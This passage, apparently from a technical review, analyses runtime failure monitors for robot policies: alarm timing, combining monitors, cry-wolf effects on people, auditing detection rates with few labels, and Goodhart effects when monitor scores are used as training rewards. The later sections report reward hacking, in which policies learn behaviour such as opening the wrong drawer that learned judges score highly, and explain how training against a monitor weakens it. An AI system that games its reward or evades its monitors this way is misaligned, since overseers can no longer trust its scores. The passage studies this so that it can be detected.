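An early alarm leaves more time to act. For each failure, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for the last point at which the robot still had at least an even chance of success. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had such a point if the policy continued alone, and 34 did if the recovery script was also available. The median last point was step 44 without the script and step 64 with it. The simple monitor raised its alarm much later, at step 133 on average.

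In failures where the robot dropped the object, the policy's last chance to recover by itself came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A monitor that raises an alarm only after a visible mistake may therefore be too late to save the attempt, though it could still prevent further damage. Late alarms aren't entirely due to the monitors, since an alarm at a random time would also have come after the last chance in about 73% of recoverable failures.

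But early alarms are based on less evidence. The simple monitor's AUROC was 0.979 over complete rollouts and 0.637 when it could use only the early part. Some of that gap arises because failed rollouts are longer. Alarms outside robotics involve a similar trade-off. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that a very early warning is more likely to prove false because the danger has more time to disappear. A hospital trial, *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*, delayed its messages to staff by 30 seconds to reduce false alarms.

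The costs can settle when to act. Suppose an early alarm has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and prevents all the harm. A later one has rates of 90% and 5% but prevents only half the harm. With a 5% base rate, the average net savings per rollout are

early: 0.03 · C_m − 0.095 · C_f

late: 0.0225 · C_m − 0.0475 · C_f

The early alarm is better if a miss is more than about 6.3 times as bad as a false stop. The late alarm is better if the ratio is between 2.1 and 6.3, and below 2.1 neither is worth raising. In the invented examples, the ratio is 90 for the pan, so the robot should use the early alarm. It is 3 for a toy retry, so the robot should wait for the late alarm, and 0.25 for a call about a toy, so it should use neither.

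C_f must also include any harm done by the stop itself. An arm that freezes while holding a hot pan over someone's hand is still dangerous, and opening the gripper would be worse. It would probably be safer to put the pan down on a heatproof surface and then call the owner. The recovery script in *RESCUE* froze the arm, sometimes lowered it and opened the gripper, and then moved the arm away. With one weakened policy, 50 of 51 failures had an even chance of recovery at some point, and the script reduced that number to 43. With a weaker policy, the script reduced it from 51 to 41 out of 87.

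### Joining several monitors

A designer might combine a monitor for clumsy motion with one that compares the motion with the instruction, and stop the robot if either raises an alarm. If their false-alarm rates are f₁ and f₂, the combined rate F satisfies

max(f₁, f₂) ≤ F ≤ min(1, f₁ + f₂)

If two monitors never raise a false alarm on the same good rollout, their combined false alarm rate F is f₁ + f₂, which is 10% when each rate is 5%. The combined rate is 9.75% if the false alarms are independent and 5% if they always coincide. With more than two monitors, the combined rate is at most the sum of the individual rates, or 100% if that sum is higher.

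The same limits apply to detection rates, so combining monitors raises the detection rate most when they catch different failures. But monitors that respond to different signals may also give different false alarms.

Agia reports that adding a vision-language model to STAC raised its detection rate in simulation from 44% to 93%, but also raised its false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. About 27% of the additional alarms would be correct at a 5% base rate, and about 7% at a 1% base rate. Under the invented costs, these alarms would justify a call about the pan at either base rate, but would barely justify a toy retry at 5% and would not justify one at 1%.

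On the real chair-pushing task, the vision-language model caught nine of ten failures with no false alarms, and STAC caught eight with one false alarm. When an alarm from either monitor counted, they caught all ten failures, with one false alarm. If the robot had stopped only when both monitors agreed, they would have caught seven, with no false alarms.

A designer can keep the combined false-alarm rate of two monitors below 5% by calibrating each to 2.5%, which requires at least 39 successful rollouts. Alternatively, the designer can put both scores on a common scale and apply max-conformal calibration to the higher one.

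Another option is to respond to a single warning in a way that causes little disruption. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that watches over older adults. Any one cue, such as closed eyes or lying down, starts a 60-second check. Someone dozing on a sofa can end the check by saying "okay", and the robot then ignores that cue until it clears. The designers expected false alarms from naps but had not tested the system in everyday use.

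### Do people stop responding?

The threshold that minimizes losses for the pan is based on the assumption that the owner answers every call, but about five in six of those calls would be false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in safety-related workplaces usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses, and the resulting false alarms can make people respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

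In an early experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms went off (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*). Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most students responded to roughly that percentage of all alarms, a habit called *probability matching*, and only about 10% responded to all or none.

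If the owner can't tell true alarms from false ones, and the consequences of answering or ignoring an alarm are always the same, the decision rule is to answer all of them or none. Under probability matching, the owner instead answers a random share of alarms equal to the monitor's precision, and so misses much of what it detects. If the monitor detects 90% of cases, this would reduce the effective detection rate to 44% at a precision of 49%, and to 14% at a precision of 15%. These figures assume that people in a kitchen behave like students in a laboratory, and they may not.

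People seem to ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people and varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left many unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could check the alarms against other information, even if checking took more effort. Workload from other tasks also affected the result.

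False alarms can do harm even when people still respond to true ones. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a cursor while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that caught every failure but raised a false alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure. This group agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, and detected failures less accurately than people with no aid. They also steered worse than people with a perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge themselves. An aid that missed 80% of failures harmed detection less.

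In some studies, people did not respond less as false alarms increased. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. It also cites earlier simulator studies in which drivers responded similarly at different false-alarm rates.

Evidence from people working with robots is more limited. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored, while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts whenever the robot was stuck or found no new area for a fixed time, and one with alerts from a learned rule. The learned rule was based on whether the robot was likely to make progress by itself and whether a person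 was likely to help.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by human help and progress | not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned rule produced fewer alerts, more exploration and a lower workload. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that unnecessary alerts reduced trust. It also can't isolate the effect of false alarms, because the two rules' alerts differed in timing and number as well as in how often they were useful.

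*See Something, Say Something* (2026) reports 82% trust in a robot that adapted its hazard warnings to the situation. But the participants were bystanders who didn't have to act, so the figure doesn't show whether they would have obeyed the warnings. None of these robot studies measures whether people gradually stop answering a robot that raises false alarms about its own mistakes, though it is reasonable to expect this cry-wolf effect.

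The experiments on checking give another reason for the robot to describe its planned motion when it calls the owner. The owner can check "I am about to lift the bowl" at a glance, but an alarm based on the spread of the policy's sampled plans gives them much less to check.

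## How can a monitor be evaluated where nobody records the truth?

To decide whether an alarm is worth raising, a designer needs the monitor's detection rate. This is hard to measure in a home, where nobody records the failures the monitor misses. It is easy to measure in a simulated benchmark, which has a programmed test of success, specifies which object the robot should go for, and can restore the same scene any number of times. Agia collects complete rollouts, labels each from its final state, and then runs the monitors on the recordings, so every missed failure gets counted.

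Even a programmed success test needs checking. In the benchmark used by *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), the test registered a success in 5 of 200 scenes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The evaluation excludes those five scenes and requires someone to watch the recording of every other claimed success. Reviewing only claimed successes removes false ones but can't find real successes that the test missed.

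### What reviewing the alarms leaves out

Suppose a company's robots complete 10,000 rollouts in customers' kitchens, and the monitor raises an alarm in 300. Reviewers watch those 300 recordings and confirm that the robot was going wrong in 120, so the precision is 40%. The detection rate is

120 / (120 + misses)

and all the misses are among the 9,700 silent rollouts, which nobody has watched. With no misses, the detection rate would be 100%. With 1,080, it would be 10%. Reviewing alarms more carefully can't tell these cases apart.

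The reviewers therefore also watch 200 silent rollouts chosen at random and find that 2 of them, or 1%, are bad. Applied to all the silent rollouts, that rate suggests about 97 misses and a detection rate of 55%. But the 95% interval for the share of bad silent rollouts runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 91%. Even if the reviewers had found no bad rollouts among the 200, the detection rate could still have been as low as 40%. If they audited 2,000 silent rollouts and again found 1% bad, the range would narrow to roughly 45% to 67%.

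The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate. There were 180 false alarms, and however many bad rollouts the monitor missed, nearly all of the 10,000 were good, so the rate is between 1.8% and 1.9%.

When an alarm stops the robot, reviewers can only guess whether the alarm was correct. For harmless tasks, the company could let the robot continue after a random share of the alarms and record the outcome.

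Small laboratory tests also produce wide intervals, even when every outcome is known. Ajith and colleagues' monitor caught 15 of 18 failures on a real robot, which gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 96%. On one real-robot task, Ahmed and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for the best of several monitors they had specified in advance. With 11 failures and 8 successes, the interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00.

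### Auditing the suspicious rollouts more often

Random audits mostly show reviewers robots doing their job. It is tempting to check the silent rollouts with the highest scores instead, since these came closest to raising an alarm. This gives a valid estimate if every silent rollout keeps some chance of selection and the reviewers correct for the unequal chances. If qᵢ is the probability of checking rollout i, then

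estimated misses = Σ 1/qᵢ

where the sum covers the bad rollouts that the reviewers found. A bad rollout with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten, and one with a 1% chance stands for a hundred. *ProEval* (2026), which concerns generative AI models, compares weights of this kind with a version adapted to drawing cases one after another without replacement.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies the idea to a robot policy that fails only about once in 2,800 rollouts. It samples risky situations more often, leaves every other situation some chance of being selected, and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The paper evaluates the policy this way, but the same calculation can be used to estimate how often a monitor misses failures.

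Checking high-scoring rollouts at a higher rate helps more when the score tracks the failures that the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor raised no alarm on 9,700 rollouts, 97 of which were failures, and reviewers check 100 of the 970 highest-scoring rollouts and 100 of the other 8,730. If 77 of the misses are in the high-scoring group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 49, compared with 68 if the reviewers choose all 200 rollouts uniformly at random. If the misses are spread evenly across both groups, the standard error from checking 100 in each group is about 87.

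A robot that smoothly lifts the wrong object may get one of the monitor's lowest scores. Score-weighted audits are therefore least efficient for the failures the monitor is worst at detecting, and a designer who suspects such failures should keep a large uniform sample.

The company will also want to stop auditing once the range is narrow enough. If it checks an ordinary confidence interval after every label and stops when the interval looks good, the stated confidence will be wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that remain valid however often the auditor checks them. It also directs audits toward the labels most likely to change the final result, though this saves less work when the cases are alike.

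### Combining a judge with a few human labels

A vision-language model could judge all 9,700 silent rollouts, but its verdicts contain errors. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of trusted labels to correct the average verdict. Let fᵢ be 1 if the judge calls rollout i bad and 0 otherwise, and let Yᵢ be the human label on the same scale. With N silent rollouts, of which people label a random n, the estimated share of bad rollouts is

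p̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers all the silent rollouts, and the second covers only the labelled ones. The estimate is the judge's mean score on all silent rollouts, corrected by its mean error on the labelled ones. It is right on average even if the judge is biased.

Suppose the judge calls 6% of the silent rollouts bad. Among the 200 that people check, it calls 11 bad, including the only 2 that are. In that sample it overstates the rate by (11 − 2)/200, or 4.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5%, or about 146 misses.

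This estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. Its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.7, because the number of judge mistakes (nine here) varies more from sample to sample than the number of real failures (two here). When only 1% of silent rollouts are bad, the judge helps only if it disagrees with people on fewer than about 1% of all silent rollouts. For example, a judge that catches half of the bad rollouts and wrongly flags one good rollout in 200 would not improve the estimate. The best judge in FailBench, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, is probably not accurate enough.

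The method is more useful when failures are common. If half of the rollouts are bad and the judge is wrong on 10% of them all, with its errors split equally between false alarms and misses, people need to label about 40% as many rollouts as they would without the judge to get the same precision.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the same estimator, with a simulator in place of the judge, to measure a policy's average performance across different objects. They ran 60 real trials, repeated each in simulation, and added hundreds of simulations with other objects. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to match the precision of using real trials alone. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed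 over 20% fewer. When they left out the hardest starting position, π0's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations brought no benefit.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator with a network that predicts real-world results and can be trained on data from older policies, other robots or other places. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 38.4%. The estimates are unbiased only if the labelled and unlabelled cases both come from deployment conditions and the network wasn't trained on the labels used for the correction.

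A correction based on old rollouts may not fit new ones, because a judge's error rates depend on the behaviour being judged. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated this for software agents with 48 groups of trajectories. Correcting the judge with group error rates from 600 earlier labels left an average error of 0.188 in the estimate, and using 4,800 labels still left 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the new episodes reduced the error to 0.020 or less, although the comparison didn't give both methods the same number of labels. For the kitchen robots, this is a reason to keep auditing after every policy update.

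### Planting mistakes with known answers

Testers can also create bad rollouts deliberately. They could tell the policy to pick up the bowl while telling the monitor that the owner asked for the cup. If the robot lifts the bowl, the monitor should raise an alarm. If it raised an alarm in 54 of 60 such tests, the detection rate would be 90%, with an interval of about 79% to 96%. In the company's kitchens, where about 2.2% of rollouts are bad, reviewers would have to watch more than 2,700 random rollouts to find 60 bad ones.

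This is a fair test for an outside judge that sees only the video and the instruction. It is less realistic for a monitor that reads the policy's activations, because the policy was told to lift the bowl. In a natural proxy failure, the activations might contain traces of the ignored request for the cup. To test that case, someone has to ask the policy for the cup in a scene where it usually lifts the bowl, and watch what it does.

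To generate their 87 unusual instructions, Darwish and colleagues first filled every action template with every suitable object and destination, which gave 234 instructions. They reduced these to 90 by requiring only that each pairing of action and object, action and destination, or object and destination appear at least once, then removed three that were already in the benchmark. Testers could use the same method to produce a manageable set of requests for a real kitchen.

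The result of a test with planted mistakes applies only to the mix of mistakes that the testers planted. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) makes a similar point: an auditor who finds no failure in generated test cases has found none in the generator's version of the target population, which may differ from real use. Planted mistakes can also be too easy to detect if, as Navasardyan and colleagues warn, they carry visible traces of how someone made them. Planted mistakes are therefore good for exposing a monitor's blind spots, but a high score on them doesn't establish how often the monitor would catch mistakes in homes.

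### Using other monitors and the owner's corrections

If two monitors' misses are independent, reviewers can estimate the total number of bad rollouts without auditing the rollouts that neither monitor flagged. Suppose reviewers confirm 120 bad rollouts among the first monitor's alarms and 90 among the second's, with 60 in both groups. The first monitor caught 60 of the second's 90, so its estimated detection rate is 60/90, or about 67%, and the estimated total is 120 divided by 60/90, or 180 bad rollouts.

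Now suppose there were another 100 rollouts in which the robot smoothly did the wrong task and neither monitor could detect it. The counts stay the same, but the first monitor's true detection rate is 120/280, or 43%. Agreement between the monitors can't reveal an error they both make. Two monitors that measure uncertainty are likely to both miss these failures, and different vision-language models may share other faults, such as a tendency to call doubtful attempts successes.

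Owners' corrections, such as "No, I meant the cup," are another source of evidence, but they are only partial labels. An owner who says nothing may be satisfied, out of the room or fetching the cup themselves, so treating every uncorrected rollout as good would overstate the detection rate. Some corrections may mean only that the owner changed their mind.

Owners' corrections can still put an upper limit on the detection rate. If owners corrected the robot in 60 rollouts that the monitor didn't flag, and reviewers confirm that all 60 were bad, the detection rate can be at most 120/180, or 67%. That would rule out much of the range from the random audit of 200, which extended up to 91%.

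### Which robot studies test monitors?

Most recent work on evaluating real robots measures how well a policy performs. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes stations that test policies on a robot arm with little supervision. After each attempt, a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 1,000 images answers a question such as "Is the drawer open?", and a second policy resets the scene. One station ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours and needed human intervention three times. Across six policies and five tasks, AutoEval's success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run evaluations.

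A high correlation helps rank policies but doesn't show that individual labels are correct. If a classifier added 6 percentage points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. In one set of 50 attempts that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the system wrongly recorded three as successes. Errors at that rate could hide every miss in the example where 1% of silent rollouts are bad. Navasardyan and colleagues note that *AutoEval* was validated as a whole, without a separate test of its classifier.

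*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has the same limitation. Its world model generated videos of what six policies would do, and GPT-5 judged whether each video showed success. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, but this compares averages for six policies, so it doesn't show whether the verdict on any one rollout was right.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) relies on human evaluators. Evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons between pairs of policies, without knowing which policies they were testing. They chose the scene and the task, ran both policies from closely matched starting conditions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, and recorded which they preferred, with a written explanation. These comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from exhaustive testing than conventional evaluation did. But the tasks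 they chose aren't a random sample of what owners ask for, so the results don't show how often the policies would fail in homes.

In a monitor audit, reviewers who know that an alarm went off may look harder for a mistake, so the company should blind them by mixing rollouts with and without alarms and hiding the monitor's scores.

Other work reduces the number of real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies using a test that can stop as soon as there is enough evidence, and reports up to 70% less evaluation than standard fixed-size tests. The test distinguishes policies faster when it uses detailed progress scores instead of only success or failure. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) provides 2,518 real rollouts of seven policies, with each rollout labelled by an operator as successful, suboptimal or failed.

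| Work | What it evaluates | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Policies | A trained classifier |
| Atreya and colleagues | Policies | Evaluators who don't know which policy is running |
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | Policies | An operator beside the robot |
| Badithela and colleagues | Policies | Real trials, supplemented by simulation |
| Luo and colleagues | Policies | Real measurements, supplemented by a learned predictor |
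| Navasardyan and colleagues | Judges of finished recordings | Labels from 14 existing datasets |
| Agia | Monitors | The final state of each rollout |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Monitors and the responses they trigger | A simulator restarted from saved states |

The tests of runtime monitors in the last two rows depend on fully labelled sets of rollouts. The methods for working with few labels appear in the rows about policies. Applying them to a monitor would mainly require redefining Y as 1 when the rollout was bad and the monitor raised no alarm. Data collected to evaluate policies can also be used to evaluate monitors. Navasardyan and colleagues already test judges on recordings from *RoboArena* and *ArmnetBench*.

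### What the reviewer has to write down

Labels that record only "task done" or "task failed" aren't enough to test whether a monitor catches proxies. Reviewers should also record which goal the robot pursued, as RoboFollow does with separate Intent and Execution scores. Darwish and colleagues' reviewers described what the robot did in free text and added tags. For the 62 infeasible requests, they noted that OpenVLA did a task from its training in 26 rollouts and acted on an object the request didn't name in 33, with some rollouts in both groups.

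Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, found that a world model can track how often robot policies succeed but still mispredict why they fail. They tested seven world models that researchers might use in place of real trials or a conventional simulator. Vision-language models and experts labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as going for the wrong target, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one, and marked the stage at which it occurred. On a set of two-armed tasks, the models' average errors in predicting how often each type occurred ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Even the model that best tracked the policies' success rates poorly predicted the stages at which different policies would fail.

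Labelling the pursued goal exposes a robot that lifts the bowl when asked for the cup, but not one that lifts the requested bowl out of habit. An auditor can test for the second case by restoring the scene and asking for the cup, the same check used to screen a calibration set. Atreya and colleagues' evaluators already restore scenes this way to compare two policies on one instruction.

Suppose the company does this for 50 randomly chosen silent successes, and in 15 of them the robot repeats the original task despite the new instruction. This suggests that the robot would have ignored a different request in about 30% of its roughly 9,600 silent successes, or nearly 2,900 rollouts, with an interval of about 18% to 45%. Because the policy's actions vary, one trial per scene is weak evidence about that rollout, but the average across scenes is still informative.

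Owners wouldn't count these rollouts as failures, and the rollouts don't change the estimated 55% detection rate for bad outcomes. But if the company claims that its monitor detects reliance on proxies, all of these rollouts are misses. Even if all 300 alarms had come from proxy-driven rollouts, the monitor would have detected only about 9% of such rollouts, or about 15% at the favourable end of the interval.

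## What happens when a monitor's score is used to train or choose policies?

Besides raising alarms, a monitor's score for how well a rollout went can be used to train a better policy or to choose between two. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers who use the verdicts of vision-language models in this way typically treat them as ground truth.

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A monitor's score may track faithful behaviour well across ordinary rollouts, but stop tracking it across rollouts selected for their high scores or produced by a policy trained to score highly.

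### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a candidate motion has a true quality t, and the monitor's score is s = t + e, where e is a random error unrelated to quality. Both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_t and σ_e. The errors average zero, and the average quality is μ. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is then

E[t | s] = μ + [σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)] · (s − μ)

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. On average, the rest of a high score's margin above μ is luck. If μ is 50 and both standard deviations are 10, the fraction is one half, so a candidate that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65.

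The middle columns of the table show what happens when a robot picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. For the last column, 1 candidate in 100 is a smooth lift of the wrong object, with a quality of 0 but a score of 110.

| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality of the pick | Expected quality with rare wrong-object lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 55 |
| 40 | 81 | 65 | 44 |
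| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 0 |

If the monitor's errors are ordinary random ones, picking the highest-scoring candidate from a larger set still gives a better result, though the score increasingly overstates its quality. If the monitor makes rare large errors, picking from 40 candidates gives a worse result than picking at random, and picking from 1,000 almost always gives the wrong object. Kwok and colleagues found that the best action kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but they assumed a perfect verifier.

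Errors that a policy can learn to produce are worse still. If the monitor's score for a motion is off by a random amount each time, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 400 attempts is off by only about 0.5 points, so the policy can gain almost nothing from the error. If the monitor overrates every lift of the bowl by 30 points, averaging doesn't remove the error, and the policy can gain those points each time it lifts the bowl. A proxy produces this second kind of error because the policy can already do the wrong task reliably.

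The danger also depends on how much influence the score has on the robot's behavior. When a robot picks the best of 40 action chunks, the score only chooses among motions the policy already proposes, and the policy doesn't change. Choosing between five policies is also a single choice, and averaging each policy's score over hundreds of rollouts removes most of the random error but none of the repeatable error. Filtering the training data changes the next policy, and the effects build up if the company does it repeatedly. Reinforcement learning gives the score the most influence, because the policy tries thousands of motions, receives a score for each as its *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat the high-scoring ones.

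### When training on a learned score works

Training on such scores can make robots much better. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to rate a finished rollout from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by changing only the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video short. They used the ratings to train a real robot arm on two tasks. Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a different arm with their own model, Robometer, starting from the π0 policy. The table shows success rates, each measured over 20 trials.

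| Task | Before training | Robometer | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | not tested | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | not tested | 80% | 45% | 90% |
| One-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% | not tested | not tested |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% | not tested | not tested |

RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two RoboReward models, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.62 on FailBench, so a judge can be unreliable across many kinds of recording and still improve a policy on a particular task. But more accurate judges seem to produce better policies. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out rollouts and the success of the policy trained on it.

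Liang and colleagues report, however, that RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. With Robometer, the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object.

Both teams also limited what training could change. They kept the policy's weights fixed and learned which random noise to feed it, so training could only select among motions the policy could already produce.

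Training from scratch gives a policy more room to find errors in the reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from random policies, without demonstrations, using only estimates of progress from video. With estimates from the paper's own model, whose training data included many clumsy and reversed motions, robots learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks. With strong general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they learned fewer than ten, because they found behaviour that the models wrongly rated as successful. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a simulated robot was trained to assemble a nut using a vision-language model's verdicts. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

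An engineer who checks the true success rate will notice a failure like that, but a policy that improves at both the instructed task and the wrong one is harder to notice.

### Success and wrong-object failures can rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight images and the instruction. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on RoboReward-8B's rating and on the simulator's true measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. In a wrong-object failure, the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and failed to open the middle one.

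| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Average Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 0.46 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23% | 26% | 0.38 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 31% | 16% | 0.38 |

Training on either learned reward raised both outcomes, while training on the true measure raised mainly success. The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, where wrong-object failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer and to 10% after training on the true measure, with 120 trials per condition. Each policy handled a single task and received no instruction, so the results concern errors in the reward rather than a policy's failure to use language.

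On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer separated successes from wrong-object failures only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. It had looked accurate before training because its AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.85, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward r minus a penalty β times the policy's distance from its starting point, π₀. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different rollouts have changed.) The best policy then gives each rollout τ a probability of

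π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^{r(τ)/β}

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all rollouts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, against an overall average of 0.32, so both became more common, while attempts that achieved little became less common. If every rollout received the average reward for its outcome, and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, compared with measured figures of 27% and 25%.

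Under strong optimisation, the very highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 rollouts in experiments that began with a different policy, which earlier training had exposed to both reward models. Of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures. In another experiment, training was limited to selecting among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. The average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

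The cause seems to be that Robometer recognises the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", its scores for the drawer rollouts fell below 0.02. When the instruction named the upper drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for wrong-object failures. Robometer's training includes mismatched instructions, but these tests suggest that too few of them describe the same action on a different object in the same scene.

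This can also mislead a company that uses the score to choose between finished policies. The policies trained on Robometer had a higher average Robometer score than those trained on the true measure, so the company would prefer them, even though they opened the wrong drawer much more often and succeeded slightly less often.

### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of fumbles but only 10% of wrong-task executions, and raises false alarms on 5% of good rollouts. The company removes every rollout that triggers an alarm and trains the next policy to imitate the rest. If that policy reproduces each kind of behaviour as often as it appears in the remaining data, two rounds of filtering change the rollouts as follows.

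| Per 1,000 rollouts | Fumbles | Wrong-task executions | Failures caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 80 | 20 | 74 | 74% |
| After one round | 9 | 20 | 10 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 20 | 3 | 14% |

The robot has improved, since total failures fall from 100 to about 20. But a company that counts only confirmed alarms will see them fall from 74 to 3 and may conclude that failures have almost disappeared. Nearly all of the remaining failures are ones the monitor can't detect, and these are as common as before.

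False alarms can strengthen a proxy when a monitor is used to filter training data. In the earlier example of a monitor calibrated on familiar tasks, the robot was asked for the cup, and the monitor flagged 26% of the rollouts in which the robot correctly fetched it and 5% of those in which it took the bowl. If the robot gets the cup in 20 of 100 attempts, discarding the flagged rollouts leaves about 15 correct ones and 76 wrong ones. The share of correct examples falls from 20% to 16%, which weakens the next policy's training signal for following the word "cup".

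Some evidence suggests that training a policy on a monitor's scores can increase wrong-object failures on a robot. Luo and colleagues prepared the policy for their second set of experiments in stages, one of which was imitation training that gave more weight to rollouts with higher Robometer scores. Wrong-object failures rose from 1 to 7 of 32 rollouts in that stage, though the sample is small.

Filtering training data by score can also improve a policy. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to find the 100 most relevant clips for a task in a collection of unlabelled robot recordings, then trained π0.5 on them. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, average success was 4.5 times as high as with the best alternative selection method. The alternatives also often found clips of the right task, but more of their clips showed failed or clumsy attempts.

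### A monitor kept out of training

Training on one monitor's score and checking the result with another's is useful only if the second monitor makes different mistakes. RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all rollouts. If a company had trained the drawer policy on Robometer and checked it with RoboReward, the check would probably have shown steady improvement, whereas a sensor on the middle drawer would have exposed the problem.

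The company also has to avoid using the second monitor to select policies. Suppose the monitor wrongly approves a bad policy 10% of the time, independently for each policy. If the company discards every policy that fails the check and trains another, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten bad policies will pass. This process selects for the monitor's errors even if its score is never used as a reward.

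The case for keeping a monitor out of training is especially strong when its score comes from the policy's own plans or activations. None of these experiments trains a policy against such a monitor, but the likely results follow from what the scores measure. A policy can reduce the spread of its sampled plans by committing more firmly to the bowl, so training it for low entropy could strengthen the proxy. Training it to change its plan when the instruction is removed would reward any response to the words, including reaching for where the named object used to be. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even though the robot followed instructions no more faithfully.

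### Gentler optimisation and more judges

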